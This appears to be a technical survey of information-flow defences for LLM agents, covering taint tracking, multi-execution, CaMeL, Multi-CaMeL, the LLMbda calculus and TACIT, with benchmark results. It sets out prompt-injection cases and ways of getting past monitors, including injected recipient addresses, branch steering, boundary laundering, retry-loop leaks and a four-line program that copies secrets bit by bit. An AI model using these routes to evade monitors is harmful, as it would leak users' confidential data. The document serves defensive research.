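Ngo and colleagues asked which policies a system can enforce on a program if it may change the program's inputs and outputs and run extra copies, but may not look at the code. They call this *black-box enforcement* and require it to be secure, meaning that every program complies when run under the system, and precise, meaning that programs which already complied behave as before. They proved that a policy can be enforced this way only if any violation shows up in finitely many finite runs. They also proved that any such policy is enforceable if at least one program satisfies it and an algorithm can determine whether a given set of observations already rules out compliance.

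The second result is surprising because a given run may conflict with infinitely many others, and there is no time to try them all. For noninterference, one extra run is enough. If two runs have the same public inputs but different public outputs, a third run with those public inputs and no secrets cannot match both outputs. A system that compares each run with its own secret-free version will therefore find any violation.

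Corrections also have to be consistent with each other. For example, a policy might require opposite outputs, 0 and 1, for opposite inputs, while the program always outputs 0. Given the input 0, a naive system runs the program on 1, finds the same output and changes its answer to 1. Given the input 1, it runs the program on 0 and again changes its answer to 1. The two answers still match, so the corrected program still breaks the policy. Ngo and colleagues solve this by putting the inputs in order and comparing each run only with the corrected outputs for inputs earlier in that order.

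Ngo and colleagues could not find any policy that becomes enforceable only when the system may also read and rewrite the code. This suggests that not knowing the code does little to limit what a system can enforce in principle. But the results assume a deterministic program that answers every input in finite time, and Ngo's doctoral thesis found a different boundary between enforceable and unenforceable policies for programs that might never answer. The general construction is also very slow. Ngo and colleagues know of no efficient way to enforce a policy that forbids any k runs from together revealing all k parts of a secret.

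### What multi-execution costs

The most obvious drawback is that the program has to run more than once. With two labels, running the copies one after the other took about twice the normal time or more on most of Devriese and Piessens's benchmarks. Running them in parallel on a dual-core computer added 2% to 25% to the time and 50% to 100% to the memory. One test that spent most of its time waiting for input and output ran faster than normal because the two copies waited in parallel.

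Agents usually need more than two labels, though. If each label is a set of permitted readers, ten people give 1,024 possible labels, and marking each one as trusted or untrusted would double that. Devriese and Piessens reduce the number by using only the labels on the inputs and outputs that appear in the program, but nobody knows those labels in advance for a script that runs other programs.

Dummy inputs can also make the public copy fail. If its customers.csv is empty, the copy may crash on a missing column and send nothing to the site, even if the total depends only on the prices. A script that stops when the customer file is malformed is not noninterfering, because its public output depends on that file, so the second theorem does not apply to it. If the public copy does not crash, it may publish a wrong number, as in the table, and a user might well prefer a blocked post. Devriese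 and Piessens suggest a warning when the copies would have sent different data. The warning would disclose something about the secret, so it should go only to people allowed to read the customer file.

Some effects must also not happen twice. If both copies of a program ask the user "Are you sure?", the user has to answer twice, and a duplicate payment would be worse. Devriese and Piessens treat an action as an input if it both has an effect and returns a result. The copy at the action's own label performs it once, and stricter copies reuse the result. If the copies make different requests, the stricter copy may wait forever for a result. For a web page, they favour giving each copy its own version of the page's contents. The equivalent for an agent's script would be a separate version of the file system for each label.

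TightLip, an earlier system that Devriese and Piessens describe, applied a similar idea to whole Linux processes, which suits an agent that runs compiled programs. When a process opened a confidential file, TightLip started a second process that received a version of the file with the confidential data removed. It then compared the two processes' requests to the operating system. The original continued while the requests matched, but after a mismatch TightLip could block the request, kill the process or let the second process take over. But all output came from the original process, and comparisons after the first mismatch meant little, so the system had to treat everything from then on as sensitive.

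Pure multi-execution also cannot publish the true total, even if Ana approves, because the public copy has no access to it. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* presents a later version that supports declassification.

### Leaks that remain when the labels are right

A program can reveal a secret by whether it finishes. If it runs forever for one value of the secret and sends a fixed message for the other, the message's arrival reveals the value, even though its content is not secret. Many guarantees do not cover this channel and are therefore called *termination-insensitive*. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), for example, proves termination-insensitive noninterference for every program in a small language for agents, including agents that generate and run code. The guarantee is also probabilistic, to allow for the randomness of language models, and it depends on an interpreter that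 runs the whole agent. *PACE* (2026), a defence that acts only when an agent calls a tool, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it.

Running time is a similar channel, because a program can take longer for one secret than for another. Multi-execution closes both channels in Devriese and Piessens's model if the public copy always runs first and never waits for the confidential one. Their proof measures time in program steps, but on a real machine the copies share a processor and memory.

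*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes how much a program can communicate through shared resources. It considers a customer who gives private data to a service and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass it on to the service's owner. Leaks through stored files and messages are easier to prevent, provided that someone identifies every kind of storage the system offers. Even a rule that stops two programs from opening the same file at once lets one signal to the other, because the second can tell whether the file is in use. The service can also encode information in its bill, which the owner has to see, or in the load that it puts on the machine. Lampson called channels like the load, which are not intended for communication, *covert channels*.

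Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this, but Lampson considered the rule impractical because ordinary programs constantly depend on the operating system. Fixing the form of the bill in advance can limit leakage through it to a few bits or tens of bits. For covert channels, the operating system can slow the program down or generate extra activity to hide its behaviour. This may take a lot of computing resources, and Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A slow leak matters less for a customer database than for a password, which is only a few dozen bits long.

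A refusal can also carry information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) considers an agent that asks for a protected file and is refused. If the refusal differs from the reply for a file that does not exist, the agent learns that the file exists and can mention this in a later message. The blocked call returned no data, so there is nothing to label. Chinaei's system records each refusal, links it to the next tool call, and blocks that call, even if it is harmless.

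Chinaei tested the leak in a single constructed scenario, where the refusal was triggered by a match on the file's path. The same refusal would have appeared if the file had not existed, so it revealed more about the policy than about the file. This suggests that a simpler precaution would work in many cases: base refusals only on public information, and give the same reply whether or not the protected item exists.

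The table below applies these results to six policies for an agent. "Exactly" means that a monitor can stop every violation without blocking any permitted action, provided it can observe and prevent all the relevant actions.

| Policy | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No network request after reading a secret file | Exactly | It is a safety property, and two states of memory are enough |
| No more than a fixed sum to any recipient per day | Exactly | The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day |
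| Nothing sent over the network depends on a secret file | Only conservatively, from one run | A violation takes two runs to show; multi-execution is exact for runs that finish, if the program is deterministic |
| No personal data to recipients outside the approved list | Only conservatively | Recognising personal data takes a fallible judge; blocking all email to other recipients is safe |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | Not at all, by a gate that must decide at once | No finite run breaks the rule, and nobody can recall a payment |
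| No request waits longer than ten seconds | Not at all | The monitor can stop the program but not the clock |

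## Can an interpreter carry a label on every value?

The two-state monitor stops report.py at its first network request after the script opens customers.csv, because the monitor has no record of which later values came from that file. The Python interpreter could keep that record, since it carries out every copy, addition and function call in the script. *Value-level tracking* means changing an interpreter so that every value it stores has a label.

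A value read from a source gets that source's label, and a constant written in the program is labeled trusted and public. The result of an operation gets the join of its inputs' labels. At each sink, the interpreter checks the value's label against the sink's rule and blocks the operation if they conflict. If report.py opens customers.csv but adds up only the prices, the total has the label of prices.csv and the post goes through. If the total also depends on how many items customers bought, the interpreter blocks the post.

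Some interpreters have carried simple labels on values for decades. Perl's taint mode marks data from outside the program, such as command-line arguments and environment variables, and stops the program from using it to run shell commands or change files. Extracting the data with a pattern match removes the mark. Ruby had a similar feature, but few programs relied on it, and Ruby's maintainers disabled it in 2019 and later removed it. In 2010, Enck and colleagues built TaintDroid, which tracked private data such as locations and phone identifiers through the interpreter that ran Android apps. They found 68 possible misuses of such data in 20 of 30 popular apps. Two years later, Kemerlis and colleagues released libdft, which follows data through the machine instructions of a compiled program and so needs no source code.

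All four ignore branches, as taint trackers usually do. In Perl, if marked data determines which of two constants is chosen, the result is still unmarked.

### A secret copied in four lines

In this program, `secret` is a confidential bit and everything else starts out public:

```
tmp = 1; out = 1
if secret == 1: tmp = 0
if tmp == 1: out = 0
post(out)
```

If the secret is 1, line 2 sets `tmp` to 0, so the program skips the assignment in line 3 and posts 1. If the secret is 0, `tmp` stays 1, line 3 sets `out` to 0, and the program posts 0. Either way, it posts the secret. Plain taint tracking misses this leak because the program assigns only constants to `tmp` and `out`, so both stay public.

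Making a variable confidential whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret does not stop the leak either. When the secret is 1, `tmp` becomes confidential, but line 3 then assigns nothing, so `out` stays public. When the secret is 0, line 2 assigns nothing, so `tmp` stays public and line 3 is an ordinary assignment in a public branch. In both cases, the assignment that would have raised the label is in the branch the program did not take. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that naively adding labels that change at run time can open a high-bandwidth covert channel. An attacker could use such a channel by, for example, repeating the four lines for each bit of a password.

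The *no-sensitive-upgrade* rule closes this gap by stopping the program if it tries to assign to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. In *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, Austin and Flanagan (2009) showed that this run-time check can guarantee noninterference without analysing the code in advance. The program above now stops at line 2 if the secret is 1, and posts 0 otherwise.

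An observer can still learn the bit from whether a post arrives, so the guarantee is termination-insensitive. A program can leak more than one bit if it produces output as it runs. Suppose it posts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and attempts a forbidden assignment when it reaches a secret number. The last post reveals the number. This takes up to 2ⁿ posts for a secret of n bits, which is impractical for an encryption key but quick for a four-digit PIN.

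The rule also stops harmless programs. If the last two lines are replaced with `post("done")`, the program no longer leaks anything, but the rule still stops it at line 2 when the secret is 1. The missing "done" then reveals the secret, which would not have leaked if the program had been allowed to finish. In a later report, *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, Austin and Flanagan call a variable like `tmp` *partially leaked*, because its label is confidential in one run and public in another. Their more permissive rule allows the assignment and stops the program only if it later branches on that variable. It would allow the "done" version and stop the original at line 3. No such refinement removes the problem completely. Russo and Sabelfeld proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that a monitor that lets labels change and examines only the current run must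 either miss some leaks or stop some programs that an analysis of the whole text would accept.

*Faceted values* avoid stopping the program. Each value can be a pair, with one version for observers entitled to the secret and another for everyone else. If the secret is 1 and the public version is a dummy 0, the program runs as follows:

1. `secret` is ⟨1 | 0⟩, and `tmp` and `out` are both 1.
2. Line 2 changes only the confidential version of `tmp`, which becomes ⟨0 | 1⟩.
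3. Line 3 changes only the public version of `out`, which becomes ⟨1 | 0⟩.
4. The public site receives 0.

If the secret is 0, the site also receives 0. *Multiple facets for dynamic information flow* (Austin and Flanagan, 2012) uses the idea behind secure multi-execution, but the interpreter simulates several runs within one and duplicates work only where the versions differ. This approach has the same drawback, since the public site may receive a number computed from dummy data.

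| Method | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain taint tracking | Posts 0 | Posts 1 |
| Raising labels in the branches taken | Posts 0 | Posts 1 |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | Posts 0 | Stops at line 2 |
| Faceted values | Posts 0 | Posts 0 |

### Code that appears while the program runs

In Python and JavaScript, `eval` runs a string as code. This makes static analysis difficult, because the string may not exist until the program runs, as when it comes from a web page or a calculation. *Staged Information Flow for JavaScript* (2009) presents a method that does as much of the analysis as possible in advance and leaves the remaining checks for run time.

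A dynamic monitor has less trouble with `eval` because the string is complete by the time the monitor has to act. The monitor can parse the string and apply its usual rules to each operation. Hedin and Sabelfeld made this argument for tracking JavaScript dynamically, and JSFlow, an interpreter they built with colleagues, works this way. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule suits this approach because it needs no information about branches the program does not take.

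The monitor needs one more rule because the string itself has a label. Whoever controls the string decides which operations run, so the monitor must treat everything the evaluated code does as happening inside a branch that depends on the string. Otherwise a web page could supply the code `recipient = "mallory"`, and the address would look trusted because it is a constant. An agent's script is always a string that a model has just written, so this rule applies to the whole script.

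Native libraries are harder to handle than `eval`. Python programs do much of their numerical work in compiled C code, where the interpreter can track only a call's arguments and its result. TaintDroid usually gave the result the taint of the arguments. This transfer rule is wrong if the library also reads a file or keeps data from an earlier call.

The interpreter loses even more label information when a script starts a child process such as `bash`, because the operating system passes the new process plain bytes and the labels stay in the interpreter's memory. Any output the process returns needs a label from another source. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that all of them pass approved commands to a system shell, seven by starting `bash` or `sh` as a child process. A label-tracking Python interpreter would therefore miss most of what these agents do.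 libdft could follow data through a compiled program, but it slows the program down and still ignores branches.

### When an adversary writes the program

Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar argued in 2008 that taint tracking's success against attacks on benign software does not carry over to malware. A web application's programmer has no reason to hide the path from a form field to a database query, so the path usually consists of copies and string operations, which a taint tracker can follow. A malware author can route the same data through branches, as in the four-line program. Tracking branches too would catch more malware, but it would also mark a lot of harmless data in ordinary programs as tainted.

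Monitors that handle implicit flows properly are meant for this harder case. For example, Austin, Disney and colleagues designed the monitor in *Dynamic Information Flow Analysis for Featherweight JavaScript* (2011) for malicious scripts on web pages.

An agent's code can belong to either category. If the model has read only the user's request, its program is probably honest, though it may contain mistakes. Once the model has read a hostile web page, the attacker may in effect be writing the program. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends assuming that anyone who gets malicious text into a prompt completely controls what the model does next. This suggests having the model write its code before it reads untrusted data.

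### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, works in that order. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern and fixes a weakness that the paper found in it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of the weakness. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model does, and a line injected into them can make it return an attacker's address. The agent then carries out the correct steps but sends the document to the attacker.

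In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A plan might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, body="Here is the document.")
```

A custom interpreter parses the program and evaluates it piece by piece, calling tools as it reaches them. It records which values each variable came from. In this plan, `address` comes from `notes`, which is untrusted, so `address` is untrusted too. Because the recipient is untrusted, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

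CaMeL calls its labels *capabilities*. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each one as a record of where a value came from and who may read it. Different parts of a tool's result can have different labels. For example, the description of a calendar event may be trusted only if the user wrote it. A policy is an ordinary Python function that examines a tool call, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. One policy allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

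CaMeL also has a strict mode that tracks branches. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), this mode makes a tool call depend on the condition that led to it, and covers exceptions that change which actions follow. The interpreter has no clock, which rules out timing attacks that rely on reading one.

CaMeL's strict mode still misses the four-line program. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which introduces the LLMbda calculus, gives a version that emails an outsider only if a customer is rich. CaMeL raises labels only in branches that the program takes, so the variable that controls the email stays public. The paper also reports that an untrusted value became trusted when it was inserted into a string literal.

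Another leak occurs outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that prompts the model for a new plan when one fails. Whether a policy blocked the plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. The loop allows many attempts, and a driver that adapts after each one can extract the whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this leak, but without a formal guarantee.

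Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a legitimate plan an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. The paper's agent operates a browser, and its plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks it and lands on a malicious site. The attacker adds nothing to the plan, but makes the agent take a harmful path already in it.

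### What CaMeL costs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the paper on TACIT, a type-checking alternative, reproduces CaMeL's own results on AgentDojo:

| Tasks completed (%) | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with o4-mini-high | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 |

One of 963 attacks succeeded with the first model and none with the second. The travel scores depend heavily on the model that writes the plan. Later runs by other teams also varied widely. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. A run of the released code for *SecureClaw* (2026), a competing defence, completed only 29 of 97, though none of 629 attacks succeeded.

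Some of the loss comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues ran each banking task three times with GPT-5.2, and CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 of 48 with them on. The rest comes largely from planning without seeing any data. The model has to write code to process a tool's result before it knows what the result looks like, so developers must document the format of every result in advance. If a result shows that another step is necessary, the agent can take that step only if the plan already includes it. Such plans grow quickly. Foerster and colleagues found that AgentDojo plans averaged about 52 lines and 4 branches, while the group's own plans for operating a computer averaged 213 lines and 40 branches.

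Garby and colleagues also separated the effect of the labels from the effect of planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that no legitimate plan for the task would include. These attacks usually fail even with the policies off, so only the other 47 combinations really test the labels.

### If one of CaMeL's tools runs arbitrary code

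CaMeL's version of Python doesn't support user-defined functions, recursion, or unrestricted `while` loops. The remaining subset is enough to connect a few tool calls, but not to write most software. An agent that has to write a data-analysis script or fix a bug would need a tool such as `run(command)` that executes code outside the CaMeL interpreter.

A policy could still check the label on the command. It would block a command copied from a web page, but it would also stop an agent from following the installation instructions in a project's README. If the plan contains `python report.py`, the command is a trusted constant and the policy allows it, even if an attacker has changed the file report.py. Once the script is running, CaMeL does not observe the files it opens or the requests it sends, so CaMeL's policies for email and web posts do not apply to them.

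The output needs a label. If a developer joins the labels on the arguments, as for an ordinary function, the output is labeled trusted and public, because the only argument is a constant. If a script printed customers.csv, the file's contents would therefore be labeled public. To be safe, the developer has to use the default for opaque programs, which CaMeL does not apply automatically. If the developer forgets, CaMeL lets forbidden flows through.

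The experiments on CaMeL mostly avoid this case because AgentDojo has a fixed set of tools with typed inputs. Foerster and colleagues faced a similar problem with `click(x, y)`, which may log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen. They left out CaMeL's data policies and kept only the plan written in advance.

An agent can even create such a tool by accident. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with policies turned off, its planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The plan was fixed in advance and the planning model never saw the file, but whoever wrote the file could still choose the tool calls.

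### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus so that a proof could cover the whole agent, including its retry loop. It is a small functional programming language with operations for sending a message to a model, receiving a reply, temporarily copying a conversation and clearing a conversation. These operations are enough to write the dual-LLM pattern as an ordinary program. The agent copies the conversation, clears the copy, uses it to ask a question about untrusted text and keeps only the answer.

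Each value has a label, and so does the conversation, whose label covers everything sent to the model. If a reply contains code, the code runs as if inside a branch that depends on the conversation, so everything it computes has a label at least as strict as the conversation's. A rule like no-sensitive-upgrade also protects the conversation. If a program would send an extra message only when a secret is true, it stops instead of sending the message.

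The calculus's noninterference theorem compares two starting states that look the same to some observer, for example because they differ only in a secret. Each gives a probability to every outcome the observer might see. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the program gets stuck or runs forever. Call the two sets of probabilities μ and ν. They are *compatible* if a third set ω exists such that

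μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every outcome, and the total of ω is at most 1.

By the theorem, two starting states that look the same always give compatible probabilities. Under plain taint tracking, the four-line program breaks this condition. It posts 0 with probability 1 for one secret and posts 1 with probability 1 for the other, so any ω at least as large as both would total at least 2. Under no-sensitive-upgrade, the program posts 0 with probability 1 for one secret and posts nothing for the other. These are compatible because setting ω to "posts 0 with probability 1" covers both.

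Compatibility also limits how much can leak. The statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average probability that the program does not finish. If the program always finishes for both secrets, μ and ν are identical and the observer learns nothing.

The theorem makes no assumption about who wrote the code or what a hostile reply contains, so it also covers the malicious programs that worried Cavallaro and colleagues. But it does depend on several other assumptions:

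- The probability of each reply depends only on the conversation so far. A model service that also remembered other conversations would not fit.
- Developers have labelled data sources correctly and put a check at every sensitive sink.
- All tools and data sources are part of the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because real tools interact with an outside world that the calculus does not describe.
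- The observer cannot measure running time.

Endorsement weakens the integrity guarantee, but a second theorem shows that it cannot weaken the confidentiality guarantee, whatever the attacker does with the untrusted data. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and also wrote the interpreter in it, so the proofs apply to the program that runs the agent, but not to the code that contacts the model over the network.

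They also built an agent called Randori in the calculus. Randori tests its code on simulated tools until it works and only then runs it on the real ones, so error messages from real data never affect the code. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Randori lets its generated code endorse data, which these tasks require. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

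Generated code must be in the calculus's own language, which no model has seen in training. If a tool starts `bash`, that work runs outside the interpreter, as in CaMeL.

### Several agents

A label can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents with no data policies. The user asked the first agent, an orchestrator, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise it and put the summary into a request to a notification agent. The database contained a hostile instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents did not act on it because their planning models never saw it. But the notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning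 model read the hostile instruction and added an email to the plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They proved that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool if users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent.

Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message. Its program can use the variables while it runs, and the variables keep their capabilities. The sender's interpreter blocks any request whose message depends on a tool's output. In the example, the message would be "Send this summary to Julie on Slack", and the summary would be a variable.

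The team tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model under each design. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with Multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL on each agent lowered the rate by 13.4 points and Multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

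Multi-CaMeL has no retry loop, so it avoids that leak, but it inherits CaMeL's failure to track branches not taken. That failure matters more here than for a single agent, because the division between message and variables relies on the same tracking. A plan like the four-line program could copy untrusted data into a message bit by bit, and the interpreter would still label the message trusted. An honest planning model is unlikely to write such a plan.

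## Can generated code be checked before it runs?

Monitors that track branches discover a problem only while the program is running, and stopping the program can reveal a secret. A compiler can instead check the program's text before it runs. No compiler can judge every program correctly, but a developer can make the agent write in a language whose compiler accepts only programs it can prove free of forbidden flows. Such a compiler also rejects some harmless programs, which soon annoys a human programmer, but an agent can read the error message and submit a new version in seconds.

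### Labels in a program's types

*JFlow* (Myers, 1999), later known as Jif, extended Java in this way. Each variable has an ordinary type, such as integer, and a label, such as secret. The label normally stays the same throughout the program. The compiler also gives each statement a *program-counter label*, which covers whatever an observer could learn from knowing that the statement ran. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, this label is secret, and the compiler rejects any assignment to a public variable.

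This rule catches the four-line program that plain taint tracking missed. If `tmp` is public, the compiler rejects line 2, which changes `tmp` inside a branch on the secret. If `tmp` is secret, line 3 branches on a secret, so `out` must be secret too, and the compiler rejects `post(out)`. The compiler examines both branches of every test, so its decision doesn't depend on which one a run would take. The rejection also reveals nothing about the secret's value, because the compiler never has it.

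The variant that ends in `post("done")` passes if `tmp` is labelled secret, although the no-sensitive-upgrade rule sometimes stops it. But because its labels are fixed, JFlow also rejects some programs that a run-time tracker would allow. For example, it rejects a program that copies a secret into `out`, overwrites `out` with 0 and then posts it, even though the site would receive only 0.

Real programs also need to release some information. A login routine has to report whether a password was correct, and that answer depends on the stored password. In JFlow, the routine can declassify the answer if it has the authority of the password file's owner. Myers's version of this routine needed only three annotations beyond ordinary Java. Existing Java libraries had no annotations, so programmers had to write wrappers that stated how data flows through the libraries.

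### How TACIT keeps secrets in a wrapper

TACIT, from the Swiss university EPFL, uses the existing Scala 3 compiler rather than introducing a new language. The agent can be any program that supports MCP. It sends snippets of Scala to TACIT, which runs only those that compile.

In TACIT, a *capability* is a value in the program that grants permission to do something, such as a handle for a file or a network connection. (CaMeL uses the same word for its labels on data.) Code can write to a file only if it holds that file's handle. An experimental Scala feature called *capture checking* records in a function's type which capabilities it holds. A function of type `String -> Int` turns text into a number and holds none, so it is *pure*. A function of type `String ->{f} Int` holds the capability `f` and may use it.

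When a snippet reads a file from a folder that the user has marked as classified, it gets the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can't open the wrapper. It can only hand a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result. Because `map` takes only pure functions, the compiler accepts the first of these lines and rejects the second:

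```
key.map(k => k.length)     // accepted
key.map(k => println(k))   // rejected: printing needs a capability
```

This also deals with implicit flows. A function inside `map` may branch on the secret, but it can't change a variable outside itself, and its result stays wrapped. Code outside `map` can't read the secret, so it can't branch on it.

An agent can still work with classified files by passing a wrapped document to a separate, trusted model, perhaps on the user's own computer, and getting back a wrapped summary. If the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent's own model receives only `Classified(****)`. The summary stays wrapped in later turns of the conversation, but the permission to use the folder ends when the block of code that requested it finishes.

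Ordinary Scala has features that let a program get around these checks, so TACIT compiles agent code in *safe mode*. Safe mode forbids unchecked type conversions, annotations that switch off checks, a module of unsafe operations, and reflection, which lets code look up functions by name at run time. It also makes the compiler track changes to variables and limits the agent to safe libraries.

Safe mode can't forbid exceptions, because even dividing by zero raises one. An agent could therefore leak a secret bit by writing a function that fails only if the bit is 1. To prevent this, TACIT catches the exception at run time and turns it into an ordinary value, which can stay inside the wrapper. This makes bugs harder to notice. The instructions for the AgentDojo version of TACIT had to include a warning to the model that after such a failure, the code appears to have worked but the user sees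 nothing.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* does not claim to close timing and termination channels.

### report.py as a typed program

With TACIT's library, the agent could write report.py roughly as follows, where `revenue` is a pure function that computes the total and returns it as text:

```
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val prices = access("/data/prices.csv").read()
  val customers = readClassified("/data/customers.csv")
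  val total = customers.map(c => revenue(prices, c))
  requestNetwork(Set("example.org")) {
    httpPost("https://example.org/totals", total)
  }
}
```

The compiler rejects the program at `httpPost` because `httpPost` needs plain text and `total` is classified. Moving the post inside `map` does not help, since the function would then hold the network capability and no longer be pure. Converting `total` to text compiles, but the site would receive only `Classified(****)`.

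If the agent computes the total from `prices` alone and posts that, the program compiles, even though it has already opened the customer file. The two-state monitor would have stopped it. But if the agent adds up the prices inside `customers.map`, the result is classified even if the function doesn't use the customer data, because the compiler goes by where the computation happens. The agent can fix this by moving the sum outside `customers.map`.

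Ana can see the true total on her screen, but the published library has no operation for approving its release, so she would have to post it herself. The library also has no sets of permitted readers, so a file is either classified or not.

### Leak attempts and completed tasks

The TACIT team tested the system on a small software project with a folder of API keys and other secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user directly asked for secrets or pretended to be entitled to them. Each model did all 131 runs twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text.

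| | Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 runs with injections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ordinary tasks completed (%) | 99.2 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |

The injections rarely worked even without the wrapper, so most of the evidence that the wrapper helps comes from the 11 malicious requests. Sonnet's lower completion rate with plain secrets may be an artefact, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

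On AgentDojo, one attack succeeded against TACIT with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same counts as for CaMeL. In TACIT's one failure, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended another. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four environments. The gap was largest in the office workspace, where TACIT completed 52.9% of tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

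These AgentDojo results provide less evidence about data flows than the first test does. Functions such as `sendMoney` have no capability in their published signatures, and according to the model's instructions, side effects inside `map` happen immediately. This suggests that code could send data out from inside the wrapper, and that the wrapper mainly kept the agent's model from reading hostile text.

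Agents usually performed no worse when they wrote typed code. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. At most 7.9% of snippets needed a retry. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

A later system from the same group, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), did less well. It lets the generated code control the agent's whole loop. On τ²-bench, its agent solved 76.0% of tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, while an agent with ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. The compiler rejected 22.4% of that model's snippets in the retail domain. With a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it rejected 89% in the telecom domain, so retries can add a lot of overhead when a model struggles to write code that compiles.

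### What TACIT has to trust

The guarantee holds even if the agent's model cooperates fully with an attacker, but it depends on the compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, and TACIT's library, whose reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala. The type system behind capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but nobody has yet extended them to safe mode's guarantees. The trusted model must not retain classified text and repeat it in answer to a later, unclassified question. The user must also put secrets in the right folders, because the compiler does not protect a password in an ordinary file.

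Some libraries need features that safe mode forbids. For example, a library may store earlier results in a hidden variable to avoid recomputing them. The library's author can mark the library `@assumeSafe`, which makes the compiler skip the safe-mode checks. If the author is wrong and one snippet can read what another has stored there, a secret can leak through a function that looks pure. Each mark is in effect a hand-written transfer rule that somebody has to verify.

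### Writing new code after seeing the data

A running program can call a compiler to check each new piece of code when the agent writes it, so the agent doesn't have to write its whole program before it sees any data, which CaMeL requires. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues for run-time tracking on the ground that static analysis can't cover code generated during a run, but that is true only of an analysis that finishes before the agent starts.

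ELBA, a system that Zhou and colleagues built in Haskell, checks generated code when it is compiled. The developer calls a function named `agent` with a task and the type of program it must return, which serves as the policy. In the bibliography example, the required type, `BibIO`, allows a program only to search DBLP, fetch an entry and append a fetched entry to the file. Fetched entries have the type `Trusted Bib`, and only the library can create values of that type. The agent may sort and filter entries, but a program that writes an invented entry doesn't compile. In a test on 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations were incorrect, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

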